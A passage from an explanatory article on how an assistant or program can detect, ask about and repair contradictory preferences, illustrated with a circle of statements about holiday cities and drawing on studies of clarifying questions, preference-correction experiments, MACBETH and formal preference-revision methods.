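| (1) "I prefer Athens to Bergen" | B ≽ C ∼ D ≻ A | Edinburgh | Bergen |
| (2) "Bergen is at least as good as Cork" | C ∼ D ≻ A ≻ B | Edinburgh | Cork or Dubrovnik |
| (3) "Cork and Dubrovnik are about the same to me" | D ≻ A ≻ B ≽ C | Edinburgh | Dubrovnik |
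| (4) "I'd take Dubrovnik over Athens" | A ≻ B ≽ C ∼ D | Edinburgh | Athens |

While Edinburgh is available, the assistant can book it without asking. If Edinburgh sells out and two or more of the other four cities are left, the assistant should ask, because the four repairs have no best city in common. The one exception is when only Cork and Dubrovnik are left. Dubrovnik is at least as good as Cork under every repair, so the assistant can book Dubrovnik.

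This extension assumes that the person would change as little as possible. An assistant would make the wrong booking for someone who has also stopped liking Edinburgh, but that can happen even when the person's statements are consistent.

### Weighing a question against its cost

Under this rule, the assistant asks whenever the repairs disagree, even if very little depends on the choice. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) considers how much is at stake. It keeps several weighted guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers the user might give to a question, and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the effort of reading and answering the question.

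In the holiday example, suppose Edinburgh has sold out and the four repairs are equally likely. Dubrovnik is a best city under two of them, so an assistant that books it without asking has a 50% chance of being wrong. A question that settles the matter would remove that risk. If going to the wrong city would be as bad for the person as losing 200 euros, the question is worth about 100 euros to them, much more than the value of a minute of their time. If the assistant only has to decide which city's photo to show first, a wrong guess does almost no harm and the question isn't worth asking.

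Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on household tasks that users wanted done in particular ways. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. In another test, users could easily correct the assistant after it had acted, and by the method's estimate, asking first often had no advantage. So an assistant has more reason to ask before it buys a non-refundable ticket than before it suggests a city that the person can reject with one click.

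Asking about everything causes its own problems. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever it detected an ambiguity in a factual question. The number of wrong assumptions per conversation fell from 0.81 to 0.28, but the number of repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83. The average conversation more than doubled in length, and the share of correct answers fell from 63% to 60%. The researchers then wrote more careful instructions based on these mistakes. With the new instructions, 39% of conversations had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions, up from 32% with no instructions about ambiguity.

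Both papers used language models to play the users. Their results show which questions are informative, but not how much real people mind answering them.

A program can easily avoid repeating questions if it keeps a good record. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask about people's taste in films, starting with general questions and moving on to specific ones. They found that storing each question with its answer helped the model avoid repeating itself. A program that asks about contradictions should likewise store each conflict it shows and the person's decision, even if they choose to leave the conflict unresolved. It can also skip the general questions, because the conflict already provides a few specific statements to discuss.

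### What people do when they see a contradiction

The decision theorist Leonard Savage once had to resolve a clash between his own choices and his theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he broke one of the theory's rules when he first met a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and then became convinced that this had been an error. Under the rule, called *independence*, someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after both have been mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions.

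In *Who accepts Savage's axiom?*, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave people who had faced Allais's problem arguments for the independence axiom and let them choose again, but violations persisted. This result is often used as evidence that people don't want to correct such inconsistencies, but it concerns independence and is only weak evidence about circular preferences. According to Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, early experiments on transitivity suggested that people did want to correct their violations. However, those experiments were small and offered weak incentives or none, and the experimenter often guided the discussion.

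*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) describes a more careful test with 110 participants, mostly students. The test covered six rules of rational choice, including transitivity and independence, and had three stages.

1. Participants decided which rules they wanted to follow. For each rule, they could let it make a choice for them or keep the choice for themselves. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C.
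2. They made 33 choices among gambles, many of which the researchers had taken from earlier experiments because people tended to break the rules there.
3. Whenever a participant's choices broke a rule that they had wanted to follow, they saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change any of the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

People might endorse a rule just because an experimenter offers it. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck added a control version of each rule with the opposite conclusion. Under the control version of transitivity, someone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get C rather than A. On average, participants chose the real rules about 85% of the time and the control versions about 10% of the time. For transitivity, the figures were 83% and 11%.

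Wanting to follow a rule didn't help people follow it. Participants broke the rules they had chosen 30% of the time and the rules they had not chosen 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows what they did about the conflicts.

| Response to a conflict | Six real rules (468 conflicts) | Transitivity only (41 conflicts) | Six control rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|---|
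| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 66% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 5% | 35% |
| Left everything as it was | 37% | 17% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 12% | 11% |

When participants resolved a conflict with a real rule, they usually changed their choices, whereas with a control rule they more often gave up the rule. This suggests that many of the original choices were mistakes by their own standards. But participants left more than a third of the conflicts with real rules unresolved.

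Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved conflicts. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at their last. That difference could be due to chance, but in another version of the experiment, in which people had more conflicts to review, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

The experiment also couldn't detect indifference, as Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge, because participants always had to pick one gamble. Someone who finds three gambles equally good and picks at random from each pair has a 25% chance of breaking transitivity without making any mistake, because two of the eight possible sets of picks form a circle. They lose nothing by changing a pick when shown the conflict, yet the change is counted as correcting an error. Someone who volunteers "I'd take Dubrovnik over Athens" is less likely to be indifferent, so they may be less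 willing to change that statement.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the overall result depended on two of the six rules. They looked at each rule separately and gave equal weight to every participant who had broken it, however often. For transitivity and *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, participants were clearly more willing to change their choices for the real rule than for the control version. Under the second of these rules, someone who picks an option from a list of three must also pick it when one of the other two is removed. For the remaining four rules, including independence, the evidence was too weak to show a difference.

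Bayle and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to see why their choices break the more complicated rules. The three rules that involve mixtures of gambles fit this explanation. The simplest rule, which requires people to make the same choice every time, does not fit. However, very few participants had chosen its control version, so there was little to compare it with.

The same researchers then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, but tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. They left out transitivity because too few people choose its control version and then break it. Participants who had broken the real rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the control version. The difference is statistically significant, but by the same measure, participants in the original laboratory data corrected 71% of their violations of this rule. Online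 participants may have paid less attention. About half of them also endorsed the control version, compared with 12% in the laboratory.

So the evidence that people want to correct circles still rests on the 41 conflicts in the original experiment. Some of those were probably easy to correct. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three sets of gambles used to test transitivity, one gamble had a clearly higher average payoff and less risk of a bad result. Anyone who chose in a circle there was probably not paying attention, but preferences among cities are rarely so clear-cut.

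Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them their own inconsistencies. Students whose choices violated transitivity by forming a circle could rank the options or decline to rank them. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the procedure. Their first choices had contained 38.1% of the possible circles, and by the end of the second session the share had fallen to 5.3%.

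Part of this fall follows from the method, because a ranking can't contain a circle, so anyone who agreed to rank the options removed it. But the students could have declined to rank them, and few circles remained. The researchers also checked whether people change their answers just because someone asks about them. About half of the time, they offered students a chance to revise pairs of choices that were already consistent. The returning students revised only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs, so the prompt alone can't explain most of the revisions. But the students could have guessed that the researchers valued consistency, and no money depended on their answers.

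These experiments give good reason to show people their contradictions, since many will want to change something. They don't justify changing people's statements for them, because a substantial minority leave a conflict as it is, and we can't tell from the experiments whether those people were tired, confused or content.

### Writing the question

A good question shows the person one minimal conflict at a time, in their own words. Quoting the person lets them spot a translation error, such as a missing "if it rains", which a paraphrase could hide.

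The person should be able to change any of the statements, add a condition to any of them or leave them all alone. In the holiday example, the assistant might write:

> Edinburgh has sold out. You said this about the other four cities:
>
> - "I prefer Athens to Bergen."
> - "Bergen is at least as good as Cork."
> - "Cork and Dubrovnik are about the same to me."
> - "I'd take Dubrovnik over Athens."
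>
> Any three of these statements are consistent, but no ranking fits all four. You can change or add a condition to any of them, or leave them as they are. What would you like to do?

Someone who doesn't see the problem could open a short explanation: "Athens is above Bergen, Bergen is level with Cork or above it, Cork is level with Dubrovnik, and Dubrovnik is above Athens." These statements form a circle, so the program can start with a different city each time to avoid always drawing attention to the same statement.

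Compare a leading version of the question:

> You said you'd take Dubrovnik over Athens, but your other answers show that you prefer Athens. Should I correct that?

This wording implies that statement (4) is the mistake, although the contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong. Statements (2) to (4) imply that Bergen is better than Athens, so the assistant could just as well have written "You said you prefer Athens to Bergen, but your other answers show that you prefer Bergen." The question also presents a deduction as the person's real preference and offers only one solution. A person in a hurry will probably agree, and the program will then record a preference for Athens that they may not have.

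Appealing to a rule can be just as leading. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated part of their experiment online with 500 people, using only the independence rule. When participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Some people apparently go along with any rule they are shown. Participants who did worse on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they gave up the rule, while those who did better did each about equally often. An assistant that announces "Rational preferences must be transitive" may therefore get consistent answers mainly from people who haven't thought much about the claim.

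Designers can test their wording with the method Benjamin and colleagues used. They can show some people consistent statements with the same three options, leaving out the sentence about rankings. If many people change something anyway, the wording is pushing them to do so.

It also helps to ask what an ambiguous phrase meant before showing the conflict, because a person who hasn't yet seen the contradiction has no reason to choose the answer that removes it. In the holiday example, the assistant could first ask what "about the same to me" meant. If the person says they haven't decided between Cork and Dubrovnik, the assistant doesn't need to ask the longer question.

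Each kind of answer leads to a different next step.

| Answer | What the program does |
|---|---|
| "Actually, I'd rather go to Athens than Dubrovnik" | It replaces D ≻ A with A ≻ D, and the ranking becomes A ≻ B ≽ C ∼ D |
| "I hadn't really decided between Cork and Dubrovnik" | It removes both links of the tie, and the ranking becomes D ≻ A ≻ B ≽ C |
| "I'd take Dubrovnik over Athens only in August" | It adds the condition and tests August separately |
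| "Leave them as they are" | It keeps all four statements and doesn't ask about this conflict again |

A condition may not remove the contradiction completely. If statement (4) applies only in August, the other three give a consistent ranking for the rest of the year, but in August all four statements apply and still form a circle. This doesn't matter for a trip in May, but for a trip in August the program has to ask whether the other three statements hold then too. The person might answer that Athens is too hot in August to be better than Bergen. Statement (1) then applies only outside August, and the August ranking is B ≽ C ∼ D ≻ A.

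If the person doesn't change the statements, the program can't work out a best city from them. It can still show the four cities side by side and let the person pick one for this trip. The statements can stay as they are, because choosing one city doesn't require ranking all four.

When there are several conflicts, the program should begin with one that affects the current choice and rerun the consistency test after each answer, because one change can resolve several conflicts at once. Asking fewer questions helps because people seem to resolve fewer conflicts as the session goes on.

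### How MACBETH suggests changes

Some software goes further and proposes specific corrections. An established example is MACBETH ("Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique"), which helps a person or group put numbers on how attractive their options are, using only their verbal judgments about differences in value (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004, *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH*).

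The person compares two options at a time. They say which is more attractive and rate the difference as very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme, or they say there is no difference. The software then looks for scores that fit all the judgments. Every difference in a higher category, such as "moderate", must be larger than every difference in a lower one, such as "weak". If no such scores exist, the software reports that the judgments are inconsistent and suggests changes that would make them consistent.

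This test can find contradictions that don't appear in a ranking. Suppose the person judges three pairs of cities as follows:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Edinburgh is better than Dubrovnik | weak |
| Dubrovnik is better than Athens | moderate |
| Edinburgh is better than Athens | weak |

The ranking Edinburgh, Dubrovnik, Athens fits all three comparisons, but the stated strengths are inconsistent. Edinburgh's lead over Athens is the sum of its lead over Dubrovnik and Dubrovnik's lead over Athens, so it must be larger than Dubrovnik's lead over Athens. But the person has put Edinburgh's lead over Athens in a lower category than Dubrovnik's.

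Either of two small changes would resolve the contradiction. The person could raise the difference between Edinburgh and Athens to moderate. Scores of 3 for Edinburgh, 2 for Dubrovnik and 0 for Athens would then fit, since the moderate differences are 3 and 2 and the weak one is 1. Or the person could lower the difference between Dubrovnik and Athens to weak, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 would fit. Changing the judgment about Edinburgh and Dubrovnik wouldn't help as long as the person still thinks Edinburgh is at least as good as Dubrovnik.

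Suggestions like these are useful because most people can't easily work out which changes would resolve a contradiction, especially in judgments about strength, where a contradiction can involve many pairs. But a suggested change is easy to accept, and the smallest change isn't always the one that best describes the person's preferences. They may have had an expensive hotel in mind when they compared Edinburgh with Athens, and no change of category would reveal that.

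A program can reduce this risk by letting people look for a solution themselves first and offering suggestions only if they ask for help. It should then show all the equally small changes together, in random order, with none selected in advance. For the holiday circle, it would show four suggestions, one for each statement, alongside the option to change nothing.

### Checking the result after the person answers

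Answering a question can make people less careful about what comes next. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Each person made three decisions, each with three fixed requirements. For each decision, the assistant gave one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences for each decision, and the recommendations then followed their answers.

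| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood them better. They had some reason to, because its recommendations reflected what they had just said, and this may explain why they accepted more of the correct ones. But they also accepted more of the faulty ones, especially when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of those recommendations, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere, even though the questions had been about preferences, not the broken requirement.

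The same could happen after someone resolves a contradiction. They have just thought about the four cities and told the assistant what to change, so they may assume the new ranking is right. The program should therefore show them the ranking and point out any comparison that follows from their change but that they never made themselves.

Suppose the person withdraws the statement that Cork and Dubrovnik are about the same. The remaining statements rank Dubrovnik above Athens, Athens above Bergen, and Bergen at least as high as Cork. Before booking anything, the assistant could ask, "This puts Dubrovnik clearly ahead of Cork. Is that right?" If the person says no, they still see the cities as roughly equal, so one of the other three statements has to change instead.

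## Repairing the statements without asking

Sometimes a program can't ask the person what to change. They may be offline when the booking has to go through, or so little may depend on the answer that a question isn't worth the interruption. If every minimal repair allows the same choice, the program can leave the contradiction alone. Otherwise it has to repair the statements itself, by removing some, weakening some, merging the clashing options into a tie or fitting scores to the whole set. (A condition such as "except in August" can also remove a contradiction, but the program would have to invent it.)

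### Removing as few statements as possible

If a program ignores one of the four statements in the holiday circle, it ends up acting on the opposite of that statement rather than leaving the comparison open. For example, if we drop "I prefer Athens to Bergen", the other statements give B ≽ C ∼ D ≻ A, which ranks Bergen above Athens. The same happens when we remove any link from a circle that still contains a strict link, because the remaining links lead from the losing option back to the winning one.

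When there are several minimal conflicts, a repair has to remove at least one statement from each. Computer scientists call such a set of removed statements a *hitting set*. If the holidaymaker adds statement (6), "Cork is better than Athens", there are two minimal conflicts, one among (1) to (4) and another among (1), (2) and (6). We can resolve both by removing (1), (2), both (3) and (6), or both (4) and (6). A program that removes as few statements as possible will drop (1) or (2), and will no longer produce the repair that puts Athens first.

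But statement (6) already follows from (3) and (4). If the person thought about Cork and Athens afresh, (6) is new evidence against (1) and (2). If they were just drawing a conclusion from (3) and (4), counting (6) as well gives those earlier statements too much weight.

If all the links are strict, finding the fewest to remove so that no circle remains is the *feedback arc set* problem. It was one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972, so no known method is fast in every case. This rarely matters for one person's remarks, since the program can search each group of connected options separately, and modern solvers can usually handle dozens of statements. For a huge set, a crude shortcut is to list the options in any order and keep either all the links that point down the list or all those that point up, whichever group is larger. Neither group can contain a circle,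 and the larger one has at least half of the links.

Economists use the same idea to measure how consistent a shopper is. The Houtman–Maks index (1985) is the largest number, or share, of a shopper's purchases that together satisfy the consistency conditions. The five holiday statements would score 4 out of 5. The index doesn't show which purchase was the mistake, and in the holiday example four different sets of statements reach the maximum.

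Vincent Mousseau and colleagues (2003) dealt with a similar problem in software for decisions with several criteria, where a person's judgments limit the possible values of the model's weights. If no values fit all the judgments, their method finds a smallest set of judgments to delete. It then excludes that set and searches again, producing a list of alternative repairs, smallest first. They meant the person to choose from this list, but a program can use the same method and take the first entry without asking.

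### Weakening statements

We can weaken x ≻ y to x ≽ y by dropping only the claim that y is not at least as good as x. *Efficient minimal preference change* (Alechina, Liu and Logan, 2015) describes a system that stores this negative claim separately from x ≽ y. None of the system's rules can derive a negative claim, so removing such a claim always takes exactly one deletion.

If we require a total preorder and can only weaken strict links, repairing the holiday statements means weakening both statement (1) and statement (4), which leaves all four cities tied. The same happens in any group of options that can all reach one another, because every strict link inside the group lies on some circle and has to be weakened. This repair is unique, and the test for strict cycles finds it in linear time, but it discards every strict preference in the group.

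We can instead weaken the tie by reading "Cork and Dubrovnik are about the same to me" as only D ≽ C. This removes the single link C ≽ D and gives D ≻ A ≻ B ≽ C, which keeps both strict statements. The tie is also the vaguest of the four statements, which is some reason to change it first. However, the new ranking puts Dubrovnik clearly above Cork, which the person may have meant to deny.

### Merging circles or counting wins

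Karnysheva and colleagues compared two automatic ways to repair a language model's answers about every pair of options. The first finds groups of options that can all reach one another, as the test for strict cycles does, and treats the options in each group as tied. The second gives each option one point for every option it beats and half a point for every tie, then ranks the options by their totals.

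Merging leaves the four holiday cities tied. To count wins instead, we have to decide how to score "Bergen is at least as good as Cork". If we count it as a win for Bergen, Dubrovnik gets 1.5 points, Athens and Bergen get 1 each, and Cork gets 0.5. If we count it as a tie, Cork moves level with Athens, and Bergen drops to last place. Dubrovnik comes first either way, but both versions go beyond what the person said about Bergen and Cork. The totals also depend on which pairs the person mentioned, so counting wins suits complete sets of comparisons better than a few volunteered remarks.

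Karnysheva and colleagues tested the methods on 40 objects that might be in a car, such as an umbrella. The models estimated how useful each object would be in 23 situations that differed in weather and destination, and the researchers compared the results with the preferences of one model user. Their distance measure adds 1 for each pair ranked in the wrong order and 0.5 for each pair tied in only one of the two rankings, so a lower score is better.

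| Model | Strict preferences kept by merging | Strict preferences kept by counting wins | Distance after merging | Distance after counting wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14% | 85% | 170.7 | 241.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 11% | 84% | 167.4 | 253.5 |
| Llama 2 | 1% | 68% | 176.9 | 254.1 |

Different methods do better on the two measures. On average, the user sorted the objects into 3.6 groups of equally useful items. Merging produced about two groups with GPT-4 and Gemini, and almost always a single group with Llama 2. Counting wins produced around 20 groups. It therefore separated many objects that the user considered equal, which the first measure doesn't penalise.

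The distance measure, however, penalizes ties only lightly. Llama 2's merged answers put nearly everything on one level, which is useless for choosing an object, yet they scored better than any result from counting wins. The share of strict preferences kept is probably more relevant for a program that has to pick something.

Merging does badly on long lists because one wrong answer can tie many items. If a model ranks 40 objects correctly but once prefers the worst to the best, all 40 lie on a circle and become tied. The 2023 models in this test were also sensitive to the order of the options, so many of their circles were probably errors. When a person makes a few careful remarks, circles are likely to be smaller, and merging loses less information.

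### Fitting scores to repeated comparisons

If a person has compared the same options many times, we can treat the contradictions as noise. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option x a positive score s(x) and assumes that the person chooses x over y with probability

s(x) / (s(x) + s(y)).

We then find the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose someone compares each pair of three cities ten times. They choose Athens over Bergen eight times, Bergen over Cork eight times, and Cork over Athens six times. The majority choices form a circle, but the best-fitting scores still rank the cities, with about 1.31 for Athens, 1 for Bergen and 0.76 for Cork.

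These scores imply that the person would choose Athens over Cork 63% of the time, but they chose it only 40% of the time. If the answers are independent, a standard test of fit rejects the model at the 1% level. The fit should therefore be checked before the fitted ranking replaces the circle, because a poor fit may mean that the person's preferences really are circular or that they used different criteria for different pairs.

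Roger Davidson extended the model to ties in 1970. The chances that x wins, that y wins and that the person calls them equal are in the proportions

s(x) : s(y) : ν√(s(x)s(y)),

where a larger ν makes ties more common. For two given options, ties are most likely when their scores are equal.

We can fit Davidson's model to the holiday statements by entering each statement once, with statement (2) as a win for Bergen. We have to leave Edinburgh out because it never loses, so its best-fitting score would be infinite. For the other four cities, the fit gives the ranking Dubrovnik, Athens, Bergen, Cork, with each score about 2.4 times the next. Four wins in a circle would have made the scores equal, but one of the four results here is a tie, so the model breaks the circle there.

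One answer per pair gives a statistical model very little evidence, and this result depends almost entirely on treating a tie as weaker evidence than a win. The method is much better suited to months of a customer's choices at a shop than to one paragraph about holidays.

### How the repairs differ on the holiday example

All the methods rank Edinburgh first. The table compares how they order the other four cities. Statement (2) counts as a win where a method requires it.

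| Repair | Resulting ranking | Best city if Edinburgh sells out | Statements contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A ≻ B | B ≽ C ∼ D ≻ A | Bergen | (1) |
| Remove B ≽ C | C ∼ D ≻ A ≻ B | Cork or Dubrovnik | (2) |
| Remove C ≽ D | D ≻ A ≻ B ≽ C | Dubrovnik | (3) |
| Remove D ≻ A | A ≻ B ≽ C ∼ D | Athens | (4) |
| Weaken both strict links, or merge the circle | A ∼ B ∼ C ∼ D | any of the four | (1) and (4) |
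| Count wins | D ≻ A ∼ B ≻ C | Dubrovnik | (1) and (3) |
| Fit Davidson's model | D ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C | Dubrovnik | (3) |

Every city is a best choice under some repair that removes a single link, so the program can't choose between these repairs by counting changes. Dubrovnik appears more often than the others, but these results aren't independent evidence. Counting wins and fitting scores both put Dubrovnik first because they treat its tie with Cork as half a win. Merging is the only repair that neither favours a city nor reverses a statement, but it denies both of the person's clear preferences.

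### Deciding which statements to trust

If some statements deserve more trust than others, the program can keep those and give up the rest. A simple method is to start with the most trusted statement and add the others in order, skipping any that would complete a strict cycle. The result depends on what we count as a reason for trust:

- **Recency.** If later statements take priority, the program keeps (5), (4), (3) and (2) and skips (1), so Bergen is the best city after Edinburgh.
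- **Confidence.** If "about the same" sounds less certain than the other remarks, the program skips (3) and chooses Dubrovnik.
- **Source.** If the person typed three of the statements but a language model inferred (2) from an old email, the program skips (2) and chooses Cork or Dubrovnik.

A program that favors earlier statements would skip (4) and choose Athens. All of these rules are reasonable in some circumstances. Favoring recent statements makes sense if months have passed between them and the person's tastes may have changed, but the order means little when all five come from one paragraph.

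Rules of this kind can also contradict each other. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues (2025), in *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts*, studied databases whose entries can't all be true, for example when one person is listed as both an associate professor and a full professor. Users write rules about which entry to keep, such as "prefer newer entries" or "prefer reliable sources". Different rules can prefer different entries and so create circles. Users can sort the rules into levels of importance, and the program then removes the circles in one of four ways:

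- *Going up* adds one level at a time, beginning with the most important, and stops at the first level that creates a circle.
- *Refined going up* doesn't stop there. At each level, it leaves out only the preferences that lie on a circle.
- *Going down* begins with all the preferences. It removes those that lie on a circle from the least important level, then from the next, until no circle is left.
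- *Grounded* keeps a preference if every circle through it contains a less important one, or one that can't be added to those already kept without creating a circle.

All four take a reasonable amount of time even in the worst case. They avoid the hard problem of finding the smallest repair by dropping all equally important preferences on a circle instead of choosing between them. If we put the holiday statements on one level, going down would remove all four links of the circle and keep Edinburgh on top. Going up would reject the whole level, including everything the person said about Edinburgh.

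The experiments show the same difference. The smallest database had 4,032 pairs of conflicting entries. With three levels of rules, going up settled 75% of the pairs, going down 90% and the grounded method 92%. With all the rules on one level, going up settled none and the other two settled 37%. Refined going up overloaded the solver even on this database. Bienvenu and colleagues suggest going down as a practical choice, because it was usually the fastest and kept nearly as many preferences as the grounded method. But they generated the dates and reliability ratings at random, so the results don't show whether the methods keep the right preferences.

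They also recommend removing circles from the direct preferences before adding anything that follows by transitivity. The same sequence makes sense for a person's statements, since otherwise the program may have to weigh comparisons that exist only because of the contradiction.

### Inferring what someone would give up first

People seldom rank their own statements by importance, but the way they talk may reveal which ones matter most. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tests whether language models can infer this. It uses 122 car requests that no car in the catalogue satisfies. Each simulated buyer has either two or four extra requirements, such as a maximum price or a minimum year, each with a hidden weight. GPT-5 wrote a short description of each buyer that reflected these weights. After a conversation with the buyer, the model being tested should drop the requirement with the lowest weight.

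The requirements are consistent because a car could meet them all, even though none in the catalogue does. Adding a new city, however, could not satisfy a circle of preferences. In both cases, the program has to guess what the person would give up first.

The table shows how often the program dropped the right requirement when it used the language model Qwen3-8B without extra training.

| Method | Four requirements, only one of which can be dropped to find a car | Four requirements, any of which can be dropped | Two requirements, either of which can be dropped |
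|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each requirement from the buyer's answer about it | 46% | 55% | 63% |
| Rate them all after reading the whole conversation | 66% | 40% | 66% |
| Compare the requirements in pairs | 49% | 13% | 49% |
| Drop whichever leaves the fewest cars | 44% | 13% | 49% |
| Let a solver find a repair, ignoring importance | 15% | 10% | 22% |

The middle column is closest to the holiday circle, where removing any one of four links is enough. A random pick there would be right 25% of the time. The best method was right 55% of the time, so the conversations did contain useful hints. Some of the errors happened earlier, when the program missed a requirement and so detected no conflict.

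The best result in the same column also differed between models, at 43% for Gemma-2-9B and 23% for Llama-3-8B. When Kurmaz trained Qwen3-8B on the task, its share of correct choices rose from 44% to 52% with separate ratings, and from 40% to 56% with ratings of the whole conversation. The test set for this comparison was small and covered all three settings.

These models are small, and the strongest current ones may well do better. But real people may give fewer hints than the buyers' descriptions, which were written to reveal what mattered to the buyers. "I'd take Dubrovnik over Athens" doesn't show how willing the person would be to give up that preference.

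### Why the smallest change isn't unique

Philosophers and logicians have studied how a rational person should revise preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Ove Hansson distinguished four kinds of change in 1995: acquiring a new preference (revision), giving one up (contraction), adding an option to those under consideration, and removing an option. Hansson adapted ideas from AGM, a theory of belief revision named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Its main principle is that someone who accepts new information should give up no more of their old beliefs than necessary.

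To apply this principle to preferences, we need a way to measure change. Hansson's measure, which Alechina and colleagues also use, counts the comparisons that appear in one order but not in the other. They give the example of Alice, who prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to bananas. She then reads about the health benefits of bananas and comes to prefer bananas to apples. At least three rankings accept the new preference and reverse only three of her six old comparisons:

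- bananas ≻ apples ≻ pears ≻ oranges
- pears ≻ oranges ≻ bananas ≻ apples
- pears ≻ bananas ≻ apples ≻ oranges

Bananas can move up, apples can move down, or both can move part of the way. All three repairs reverse the same number of comparisons, and no ranking of the four fruits with bananas above apples reverses fewer, so this measure gives no basis for choosing between them. Yet the choice affects which fruit is Alice's favourite. Her reason for changing her mind can help. She learned something good about bananas and nothing bad about apples, so moving bananas up seems the most sensible.

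Finding a smallest change is easy if Alice has to give up only one preference. She gives up "apples are better than bananas" and, for each fruit ranked between the two, either the comparison between apples and that fruit or the one between that fruit and bananas. The work grows in proportion to the number of fruits. Finding a smallest change that gives up several preferences at once is NP-hard, and giving them up one at a time can remove too much. Suppose someone ranks x ≻ y ≻ z and wants to give up both x ≻ z and x ≻ y. Removing these two is enough, and y ≻ z can stay. But a program that begins with x ≻ z may also delete y ≻ z to stop x ≻ z from following again, and when it then deletes x ≻ y, no preferences are left.

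Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, ask what makes a series of such choices coherent. They begin with a strict ranking and some new preferences that have to be accepted. The *direct comparisons* are those between neighbours in the old ranking. Their four postulates, or basic requirements, amount to the following:

1. The revised order consists of the new preferences, some of the old direct comparisons and whatever follows from these.
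2. It keeps every old comparison that doesn't form a circle with the new preferences.
3. Suppose more preferences arrive later. Revising by all the new preferences together must not produce any comparison that we couldn't get by revising by the first ones and then adding the later ones.
4. If adding the later ones causes no contradiction, revising by everything together must also keep every comparison obtained that way.

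Suppose the old ranking is x ≻ y ≻ z and the new preference is z ≻ x. The program can keep x ≻ y, which gives z ≻ x ≻ y, or keep y ≻ z, which gives y ≻ z ≻ x. It can also give up both and keep only z ≻ x. The postulates allow all three, but they rule out an order with just z ≻ x and z ≻ y, because z ≻ y is in neither the old ranking nor the new information and doesn't follow from z ≻ x.

Haret and Wallner prove that any method satisfying the postulates works as if it had ranked the old direct comparisons by importance. The method adds these comparisons to the new preferences, starting with the most important, and skips any that would create a circle. If equally important comparisons can't all be added, it skips all of them. A program that satisfies the postulates therefore has an implicit ranking, even if its designers never wrote one down, but the theorem doesn't establish which ranking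 is right.

The result holds only if later information doesn't interfere with the earlier choice in a certain way. Suppose the old ranking is w ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z, the new preference is z ≻ w, and y ≻ z is the least important comparison. The program keeps w ≻ x and x ≻ y and gives up y ≻ z. If y ≻ w is then added, the program must also drop w ≻ x or x ≻ y, and dropping either one lets y ≻ z fit again, however unimportant it is. The third postulate rules out this return of y ≻ z, so Haret and Wallner don't apply it to such cases.

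Hansson, by contrast, thought priorities unsuitable for revising preferences, because moving either of the two options can accommodate a new preference. Alice's case supports this. With only a list of which old comparisons matter most, she can't specify that bananas should move and apples should stay where they are. But she still needs a reason to choose among the smallest changes, and counting the changes doesn't provide one.

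Both approaches also assume that the new preference is correct. For the holiday statements, they would accept statement (4) because it came last, and change one of the first three. Athens could then never come first among the four cities. Accepting the last statement is reasonable if the person has just returned to correct their list, but not if they happened to mention Dubrovnik at the end of a paragraph. Haret and Wallner's theory also covers only strict preferences, so it would need to be extended to handle the tie between Cork and Dubrovnik.

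### What to record and disclose

Since the statements alone rarely justify one repair over another, a program that makes one silently should make it easy to find and undo. It should keep the person's original words and links unchanged, and store the repaired order separately, together with:

- the minimal conflict that led to the repair
- the statements it removed or weakened, and the rule it used to choose them
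- other repairs that were just as small, and the choices they would have led to
- the comparisons in the new order that the person never made or that contradict what they said.

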